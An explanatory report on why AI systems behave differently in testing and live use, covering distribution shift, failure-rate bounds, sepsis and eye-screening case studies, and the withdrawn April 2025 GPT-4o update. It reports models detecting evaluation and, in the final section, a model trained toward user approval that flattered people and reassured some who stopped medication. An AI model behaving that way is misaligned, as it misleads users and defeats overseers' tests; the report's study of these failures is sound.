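# Why AI systems behave differently in testing and in live use, and the case for monitoring them until retirement

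## What separates a test from live use

Developers usually examine an artificial intelligence (AI) system first in a testing environment, a controlled setting where they choose the inputs, tools and conditions. After release, the system works in a live environment, which engineers call production, where it serves real users or acts on real systems. Any measurement the developer makes before release is a pre-deployment evaluation. Most are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. If the tasks involve running code or using the internet, testers tend to put the system in a sandbox, a testing environment that they have sealed off, or believe they have, so that the system's actions cannot affect anything real.

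Good test results often give a reason to expect good behaviour after release, but *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists several reasons why that expectation can fail. The same input can produce different outputs. Real users interact with a system in far more ways than a controlled test can include. A live system has many parts besides the model, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated. Rao and colleagues conclude that developers have to keep measuring after release. Whether they should continue until the system is retired, which may be years later, is a harder question that depends on how testing and live use differ and whether those differences change over time.

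### A result belongs to a configuration

Most of the recent evidence concerns large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from enormous amounts of text how to reply to what a user types. The model itself is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which is never used on its own. A company deploys it with standing instructions (the system prompt), tools such as web search, memory, and a program that passes text between them. Engineers call the surrounding software a scaffold or harness. When this software lets the model use tools to carry out a task over many steps, the model and software together are called an agent.

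Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write this as

B = f(M, S, C)

where B is the behaviour of the deployed system, M the weights, S the scaffold and C the context: who the users are, what they use the system for, who supervises it. They ask the reader to imagine two medical services that run on the same model. One passes each question straight to the model and returns its first reply. The other makes the model ask about medical history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. A doctor who asks both about a drug interaction gets an answer from the direct service and a request for missing details from the cautious one. The weights are identical, so no examination of the weights could have told the services apart. Evidence therefore holds for the configuration (M, S, C) in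 which someone collected it. Carrying it over to another configuration takes a separate argument that the differences do not matter.

This logic is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how much the scaffold matters in practice. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested this in a small experiment. They gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical prompts under four different system prompts, producing 180 transcripts. Two raters, who did not know which system prompt had been used, scored each transcript from 0 to 2 on how much it helped the user check the answer. An instruction to state assumptions and uncertainties raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00, but GPT-4o scored 0.33 with or without it. So a developer cannot assume that a scaffold will affect two models in the same way. The experiment had no real users and varied only the system prompt, which is a small part of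 what S can include.

Much larger effects appear on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model, at its highest effort setting, scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 98.6% with a harness that preserves its reasoning between steps. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar jump in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, while OpenAI's own products do neither. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark,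 found the same pattern.

In this case the test made the system look worse than the live product, so tests can understate live performance as well as overstate it. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms. That is a reasonable goal, but it is different from predicting how a product will perform.

Less visible parts of the configuration matter too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, reports that changing only the scaffold moved scores on a popular coding benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It also found that the same open model scored differently depending on which company's servers ran it, partly because some servers returned empty or cut-off replies.

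Even the choice of chips can make the same model answer differently. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change the result, and that order can depend on how many requests a chip handles at once. A tiny rounding difference can lead the model to pick a different word, which then changes the rest of the reply. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured this effect by running the same models on different numbers and types of chip. According to a summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9% across 12 hardware setups, even though the models were set to always pick the most likely word. The variation was much smaller on a larger and easier set of problems, so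 the effect can be ignored for most purposes.

### How live use departs from the test

Test and live environments can differ in the inputs a system receives and in how those inputs relate to the correct answers or real outcomes. Statisticians write the probability of each input x as P(x), and the probability of each answer or outcome y given that input as P(y|x). A distribution shift is a difference in either probability between the data developers used to build and test a system and the data it processes in use. A shift that develops over time while the system is in service is called drift.

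The inputs may change while the right answers stay put:

P_test(x) ≠ P_live(x), but P_test(y|x) = P_live(y|x)

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons, which were not in its training data. In concept shift, the relation changes, so that P_test(y|x) ≠ P_live(y|x). When an election brings in a new prime minister, for example, the correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" changes. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) distinguishes a further type, prior probability shift, in which only the proportions of the answers change. This happens when a diagnostic program moves from a specialist clinic, where most patients are sick,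 to a general practice, where most are well.

An engineer monitoring a live system can spot covariate shift from the inputs alone, by comparing this month's with those in the test. To spot concept shift, the engineer also needs the correct answers, which may arrive late or never.

Two things complicate this division. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that a shift in P(y|x) has no clear definition for inputs that occur in only one of the environments. If nothing like x was in the test, there is no tested relation to compare with the live one. This is probably common with chatbots, because people can type anything into them. Deploying a system can also change the relation it has learned, as *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows for programs that inform decisions. Suppose a hospital program predicts which patients will deteriorate, and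 nurses give those patients extra care. Some of them now recover because the prediction led to that care. The same x then leads to a different y, which makes the program look less accurate.

The surrounding software can also differ between testing and live use, and it can change long after the test. A company that rewrites its system prompt or connects a new tool changes S in the formula above, even though the weights stay the same. Its old test results then apply to a configuration that no longer exists.

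The length of a conversation also affects how well models perform. Most benchmarks pose a complete question and score one reply, whereas people explain what they want bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) simulated this by spreading instructions over several turns. Across six kinds of task, the 15 models they tested did 39% worse on average than when they received everything at once. Most of the loss came from unreliability, meaning a wider gap between a model's best and worst attempts, and models that made a mistake early on tended not to recover. Those models are now old, but Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in 17 models on clinical questions in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*. When the models saw the possible answers one after another instead of together, their accuracy and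 how often they held back from wrong suggestions fell by an average of up to 30%.

Users also adapt. In a sample of ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI found that six months after signing up, people were sending 50% more messages a day and had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. The system's inputs would therefore have changed even if no new users had joined. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. This is called evaluation awareness, whether or not the model then behaves differently.

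### Breaking the gap into assumptions

It would help to know how much each of these differences costs. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, offer a rough way of working it out. Every benchmark, in their account, rests on assumptions about live use that its designers seldom write down. They write the performance of a model f on the benchmark as R_B(f) and its performance in deployment as R_D(f), and split the difference into a sum:

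R_D(f) − R_B(f) ≈ Σ Γ_a

Each Γ_a (gamma) is the change in performance from dropping one assumption, a. If every assumption holds, all the terms are near zero and the benchmark predicts live performance.

Raman and colleagues use a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues as their example. In the trial, members of the public used language models to identify a patient's condition. Given complete descriptions written by doctors, the models named the right condition 95% of the time. When Raman and colleagues replaced these with questions written by patients, still as single messages, accuracy fell to 83%. They then let the conversation run over several turns, and accuracy fell to 64%. In the trial itself, where people talked to the model and then decided for themselves, accuracy was 34%, which is 61 percentage points lower than with the doctors' descriptions.

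The sum is only approximate because the assumptions interact, so the size of each term depends on the order in which the assumptions are dropped. If the researchers had introduced long conversations first, that step might have accounted for, say, 25 points and the patients' wording for only 6. The total would still be 31, but the causes would rank differently. Raman and colleagues accept this and recommend the method only as a guide to which assumptions most need testing; an assumption that accounts for many points in several different orders very likely needs it. The final 30 points deserve more suspicion than they get in the paper. Nobody measured them directly; they are what remained after the other two steps, so they include anything those steps missed.

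Still, the split between the 31 points and the 30 is the most useful part of the analysis. The 31 points come from what the paper calls task assumptions, which a researcher can check by comparing test conversations with live ones. A better benchmark could remove those points. The paper attributes the other 30 to outcome assumptions, such as the assumption that the patient will act on the model's answer. Conversations can't confirm that, because the evidence is what people do afterwards. So in this one case, about half of the gap would have remained with any benchmark. Raman and colleagues make an exception for fields like coding, where they think a sandbox represents live use well. That seems too optimistic, given how much changing the scaffold can move a coding score.

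### How little a clean test rules out

Suppose none of this applied, and the test matched live use perfectly. There would still be a limit to what it could show, and it comes from simple arithmetic. Let p be the probability that the system fails in any one conversation, and let the conversations be independent. The probability of n test conversations without a single failure is then (1 − p)^n. The question is how large p could be without making such a clean run too surprising to believe. By convention "too surprising" means a probability below 5%, so the boundary lies where

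(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. Hence np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

If a developer runs 3,000 test prompts and sees no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. In a live system that handles 10 million conversations a day, that rate would mean up to 10,000 failures a day. Ten million is a modest figure, since UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 at about 2.5 billion messages a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day at 10 million conversations, the developer would need 30 million tests without a failure, equal to three days of live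 traffic.

The 10,000 is an upper limit, not a forecast, and the true number may be zero. Drug safety specialists have long worked with the same rule, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* repeats the accompanying warning that the absence of a side effect in a trial does not show that the drug never causes it. Specialists keep collecting reports after a drug reaches the market.

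The derivation assumes that the test cases are a random sample of live use. Usually they are not, because developers write prompts themselves, collect difficult ones, or reuse a public benchmark. The rule then gives a bound on failures among prompts of that sort, and the live rate can be higher or lower. The rule also assumes that the tester would recognise a failure on seeing one.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two reasons a test can miss failures. Its queries may differ from live ones, or there may be too few of them. Evaluation sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. The paper partly addresses the second problem by estimating the probability that each query will produce a harmful reply, which is often tiny but above zero, instead of recording whether it did. It then extrapolates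 from the ten riskiest test queries to the riskiest query one should expect in a much larger set. When the method used samples of 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But it assumes that test and live queries come from the same distribution, so it doesn't address the first problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar, 2026) starts from the premise that random sampling is hopeless for the very rarest failures, and searches the model's internal activity instead.

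Another weakness of the rule of three is that the tester must fix n in advance. If the tester checks the tally every evening and stops when it seems good enough, the guarantee no longer holds. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, address this with a bound on the probability that the next session will bring a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The bound stays valid whenever the tester chooses to stop. On records of real coding sessions, with 538 kinds of failure, their procedure needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that this probability was below 10%.

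Their method can also correct for a test with the wrong mix of tasks by giving more weight to tasks that are more common in live use than in the test. To do this, the tester has to know how much more common those tasks are. Li and colleagues note that data from past chats and volunteer testers may not match future use, and nobody yet has data on next year's users to set the right weights.

### Releasing, watching and withdrawing a system

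A developer can test a new version on inputs closer to those of live use by releasing it gradually. In a canary release, the new version first handles a small share of live traffic, so that faults show before they affect everyone. If that share is 1% of 10 million daily conversations, one day without failures would lower the bound on the failure rate to 0.003%. The bound holds only if the 1% is a random sample and someone would notice each failure.

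In an A/B test, the developer gives some live users the new version and others the old one over the same period, then compares how they respond. A holiday or a news event does not distort the result, because it affects both groups. What the developer learns depends on what it measures. Vishwarupe and colleagues object that clicks, retention and completed tasks show whether a system serves the company's goals, but not whether users can check its answers.

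The usual response to a fault in live use is a rollback, which means returning to an earlier version. A rollback is quick when the earlier version is still available and still works with the software around it, but it does not undo what the faulty version has already done, such as sending an email or giving advice that somebody followed.

Monitoring means measuring a system once it is in at least partial live use. Rao and colleagues define it broadly, to include both automatic tracking of every request and occasional field studies. Measuring a system during a canary release also counts, so monitoring overlaps with the last stage of testing, when the developer can still cancel the release based on the results.

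Deprecation is notice that a system is still available but will be retired. Retirement is its withdrawal from ordinary use. This involves decommissioning, which means shutting the system down, removing access and dependencies, and deciding what happens to data and records. A system reaches end of life only when no live copy of it, and nothing that depends on it, is still running. That can be well after retirement, because a company may take a model out of its own app while a customer's forgotten program keeps sending it requests every night.

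## Medical AI that did worse in hospitals than in development

Hospitals record what happens to each patient, so researchers can check whether an AI system's predictions came true. They have done this repeatedly for the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns doctors that a patient may have sepsis. Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and about one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't recognize sepsis as it develops, so a reliable early warning would be very useful. Hundreds of hospitals turned on the model, which is made by Epic Systems. Epic also sells the patient-record software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems use, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

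### What the alarm predicts

Epic released the first version in 2018. It is a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each item in the patient's record by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and converts the total z into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Multiplying p by 100 gives a score from 0 to 100, which the software recalculates every 15 minutes. Karandeep Singh, who headed the University of Michigan hospital's committee overseeing such tools, explained in the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is meant to be the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours.

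Each hospital decides how high the score must be to trigger an alert. Lowering the threshold reduces the risk of missing patients but produces more alerts (MedCity News, 2021). Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan chose 6. No threshold can avoid both false alerts and missed cases if some patients without sepsis score higher than some patients with it.

Researchers therefore also use a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

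### Two-thirds of cases missed

Epic built its sepsis prediction model on 405,000 hospital visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it at Michigan, which was not one of the three. They compared the model's scores with what happened to patients in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and found an AUROC of 0.63.

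With the alert threshold at 6, the figures in the paper work out as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, and raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays. Only 12% of those alerts were right, so staff who responded to every patient's first alert would have examined about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

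Even that overstates how useful the alarm was, because doctors had already noticed many of the patients it caught. Wong and colleagues found that the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But their threshold of 6 was within the range Epic suggested, and it missed 67% of cases. A higher threshold would have missed more and could not have changed the AUROC.

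### Signs that doctors already suspected sepsis

Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and hospitals differ in how they bill. It had also set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The developers had therefore trained and tested the model on cases that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised them, although an alarm is most useful for cases they have not recognised.

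The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which made this worse. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. At 12:15 the order pushes up the patient's score and triggers an alert, and at 12:55 the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. The alert would count as 40 minutes' warning, but the doctor learned nothing from it. Researchers call this label leakage, meaning that information about the answer has slipped into the inputs.

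*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the accuracy came from such predictions. The researchers used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They treated four kinds of order as signs that a doctor suspected sepsis: antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture, or a test for lactate, an acid that builds up in the blood of very sick patients. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the definition of sepsis. The researchers then removed the later predictions in stages.

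| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of a doctor's suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

So the same model can look good or useless on the same patients, depending on which predictions the evaluator counts. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) described the last result as no better than a coin toss.

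Leakage may explain only part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47. Predictions made earlier in a stay are harder for any model because the record contains less. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If that is a fair guide, about 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop came from the harder task and the other 0.06 from its reliance on doctors' orders. This split is rough because the two models differ in other ways, but whatever the cause, the alarm was no help when staff needed it.

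### COVID-19 and the pause at Michigan

The data in the first Michigan study end in October 2019, so the alarm was already doing badly before the pandemic changed the mix of patients. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts at hospitals in four health systems before and after each system's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before the first case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. The share of patients who triggered an alert had risen from 9% to 21%.

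After nurses at Michigan complained, the hospital turned the alerts off in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter that Singh co-wrote, attributed the spurious alerts to distribution shift. They argued that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is concept shift. Wong, Cao and colleagues offered another explanation for the rising share. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and sicker patients get higher scores. That alone would be covariate shift, and the alerts might have been as accurate as before.

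Both could easily have happened at once. Suppose that before the pandemic, 20 of 100 patients with a fever and fast breathing had bacterial sepsis. Another 100 patients with the same signs then arrive with COVID-19, and two of them also have bacterial sepsis. The share with bacterial sepsis falls from 20% to 11%. Because the model's weights are fixed, it gives the new patients the same scores as the old ones, so the number of alerts doubles and each alert is about half as likely to be right.

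Counting alerts would reveal the doubling but not the fall in accuracy, and the study of 24 hospitals didn't measure accuracy. The evidence therefore doesn't show how much of each kind of shift occurred. Michigan didn't need to know this before acting, because even accurate alerts are a burden when staff are overwhelmed, and many hospitals had designed their response to an alert around bacterial infection.

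Finlayson and colleagues write that the hospital's committee decided to "decommission" the model, but the hospital only paused it. Singh described the threshold of 6 in the present tense when the university publicised the study of alerts. Version 1 was still triggering alerts at Michigan until the hospital adopted its successor in late 2024.

### The second version

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had begun work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the critical Michigan study appeared. Version 2 came out in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one weighted sum, and each hospital can train it further on data from its own past patients. Epic also switched from defining sepsis by billing codes to using Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and failing organs.

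The new version is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Version 2 had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the system, and version 1 had between 0.65 and 0.84. When the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, version 2 had 0.80 to 0.90. These results are close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, so this time the model performed about as well in hospitals as it had in development.

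False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, staff would face 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied a neighbour's threshold could catch a very different share of cases. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, when the model can't give a reliable score.

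A further weakness of a live evaluation like this one is that the alerts can affect which patients count as sepsis cases. Sepsis-3 identifies suspected infection partly from the cultures and antibiotics that doctors order, so if an alert prompts a doctor to order them, the alert is more likely to look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that recorded sepsis hadn't become more common after the switch, which is reassuring but doesn't rule the problem out.

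In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by running version 2 silently, so that no doctor saw the scores. Across 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts, the AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Their results on early warning are less clear than their discussion suggests. They report no significant loss of accuracy before doctors suspected sepsis, but under the Sepsis-3 definition the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order.

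The choice of patients matters about as much. About 68% of these visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and most of them were easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75. The new model's 0.89 is therefore not directly comparable with the old model's 0.63, which came from hospital stays only. The study that ran both versions on the same patients gives a fairer measure of the improvement.

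Hospitals can keep using an old version after a better one is released. In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations were using version 2 and more than 100 were still using version 1. A 2026 review of the published evaluations put the sepsis model's average AUROC at 0.65, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models.

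According to TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*, Epic's separate model for children caught 36% of the 189 sepsis cases among 166,943 emergency visits in New York, and only 3% of its alerts were right. Because there were so few cases, the 36% could be off by several points either way, but the alarm would still be poor at the top of that range.

Sepsis alarms may still work. In May 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a rival system from Johns Hopkins University that monitors patients before doctors suspect sepsis. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) gives the university's own figure for the reduction in deaths, nearly 20%.

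### An eye-screening system in Thai clinics

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes, depended on a nurse taking a good photograph of the back of the eye, whereas the sepsis model received its inputs automatically from existing hospital records. In development, Google's system had been about as accurate as specialists. Beede and colleagues followed its use in 11 clinics in Thailand for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020).

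In the first six months the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room they could darken, and pupils shrink in bright light, which spoils the photograph. Rejecting a bad image is a sensible precaution, but in these clinics it meant sending the patient to a specialist elsewhere, sometimes when the nurse could see nothing wrong in the picture. The system ran on a remote server, so staff had to upload each image, which took a minute or more over a slow connection. At one clinic, a two-hour internet failure halved the number of patients staff could screen that day. Testing the system's accuracy on good images would not have revealed these problems.

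### How often models get worse with age

Models can also deteriorate in ordinary times, without a shock as extreme as COVID-19. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela and colleagues (2022) trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, then tested them without retraining on data from progressively later dates. They found some deterioration over time in 91% of the combinations of model and dataset. Some models got worse gradually, others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly, and in some the errors mainly became more variable.

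The study is good evidence that a model can get worse without anyone changing it, and that its accuracy on the day of release doesn't reveal when this will happen. It doesn't support the common summary that "91% of AI models degrade", because the 32 datasets were not a random sample of AI systems in use. The figure also doesn't show how fast models deteriorate or whether the loss is large enough to matter. The models tested were fairly small programs for predicting numbers, and nobody updated them, whereas many companies retrain theirs regularly. Decline isn't inevitable over shorter periods either. Dutta and colleagues checked the second sepsis model week by week for almost six months and found none.

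### Medical answers in English and Hausa

Each of these systems was built to make one narrow prediction. People now also ask general language models medical questions, and they may do so in a language other than the one developers tested most. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues tested this in *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (July 2026), using 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis written in both English and Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and nearby countries. One question was whether a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months can stop treatment. The correct answer is no, because stopping early encourages drug resistance.

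Five of the six models were small enough to run on an ordinary computer without internet access, as a clinic with a poor connection might need. The sixth was a frontier model, one of the most capable available, which the researchers used through Google's Gemini service. Two fluent Hausa speakers independently scored each answer against Nigerian treatment guidelines: 2 for correct, 1 for partly correct, 0 for wrong or unintelligible, and −1 for actively harmful. The small models' average score fell from 1.57 in English to −0.03 in Hausa, while the frontier model's fell from 2.00 to 1.75.

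This is an unusually pure case of covariate shift, since the right treatment for malaria is the same in either language. One of the small models gave no answer to most of the Hausa questions, and another answered some of them in Swahili. Others gave fluent, confident and wrong advice, which is more dangerous because the person asking may have no way to tell that it's wrong. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at Google, argues that developers can't rely on complaints alone to find such faults. The nurses at Michigan could notice too many alerts, but a patient who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain.

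The small models' overall drop is large enough to take seriously, even though it comes from only 12 questions. The share of harmful answers is less certain. The researchers first rated 38% of the small models' Hausa answers as harmful, then 25% after settling disagreements over whether an unintelligible reply to an emergency counts as harm.

The comparison with the frontier model is the weakest part of the study. Five small models answered 12 questions in two languages, giving 120 of the study's 128 answers. The frontier model gave only the other eight, because the rest of its calls failed with service errors. The average scores for each disease fit only if all eight were about tuberculosis. On the same four tuberculosis questions in Hausa, the small models still scored far lower, averaging about 0.05 against the frontier model's 1.75. But Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the fault lies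 with the small models and not with Hausa or the medical material, and they have no frontier answers on malaria or sickle cell disease to support that.

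## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests and was withdrawn within days

A company that runs a general chatbot seldom learns how the chatbot's advice turned out, so it judges the chatbot partly by whether users liked the replies. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after users in a small live trial liked it. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

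Researchers call this fault sycophancy, meaning that the model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's main account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reported that it reassured people who said they had stopped taking their medication. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

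### How the training came to favour flattery

OpenAI had already updated GPT-4o several times since its launch in May 2024. For each update, engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them in one model. They first train the model to imitate good replies and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and the training process scores them and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, some for whether a reply is correct or safe and others for whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

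The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI did not publish the weighting, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while signals based on user approval give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the approval signals have a share w of the total weight, the honest reply leads by

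0.2(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.2 − 0.6w

Training therefore favours the honest reply only while w is below one third. One change that moves 20% of the weight to user approval looks harmless. Two such changes move 40%, so training favours the flattering reply, even though engineers who tested each change alone would have found nothing wrong.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert (2025) suggests another explanation. OpenAI had probably trained a separate model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and reinforcement learning tends to pursue whichever reward is easiest to raise. Lambert was inferring this from outside the company, but Meta later reported similar trouble with its social chatbots. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that models predicting a thumbs-up were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement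 learning. Users often gave the thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, so the predictor learned to favour flattery. They also tended to rate the final answer and not the clarifying questions, so it learned to favour long answers over useful questions.

### What each check found

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Their report and OpenAI's account give these results for the four main parts of the review:

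| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Expert spot checks | How the model came across in conversation | Some testers felt something was off |
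| Small A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users liked it |

None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the review. A failed safety evaluation could block a launch, but OpenAI had no comparable rule for problems with a model's personality.

A version known inside the company as HH clearly won the A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, disagreed, and one member said HH had felt off. The reporters describe it as too eager to prolong the conversation and validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had opened a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy.

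That warning is more specific than the one in OpenAI's account, which says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers worried more about tone and style. The two versions may be compatible, since excessive validation can seem like a matter of tone. Either way, OpenAI trusted the users' reactions more than the testers' concerns and launched the update.

### From release to rollback

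OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced that it had improved "both intelligence and personality". Neowin (2025) reported that the company gave no new benchmark results because the improvements were hard to quantify. The update was available only in ChatGPT, not through the API, the connection that lets other programs use a model. Most outside evaluations of language models use the API, according to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), so researchers could not run their usual tests on the update.

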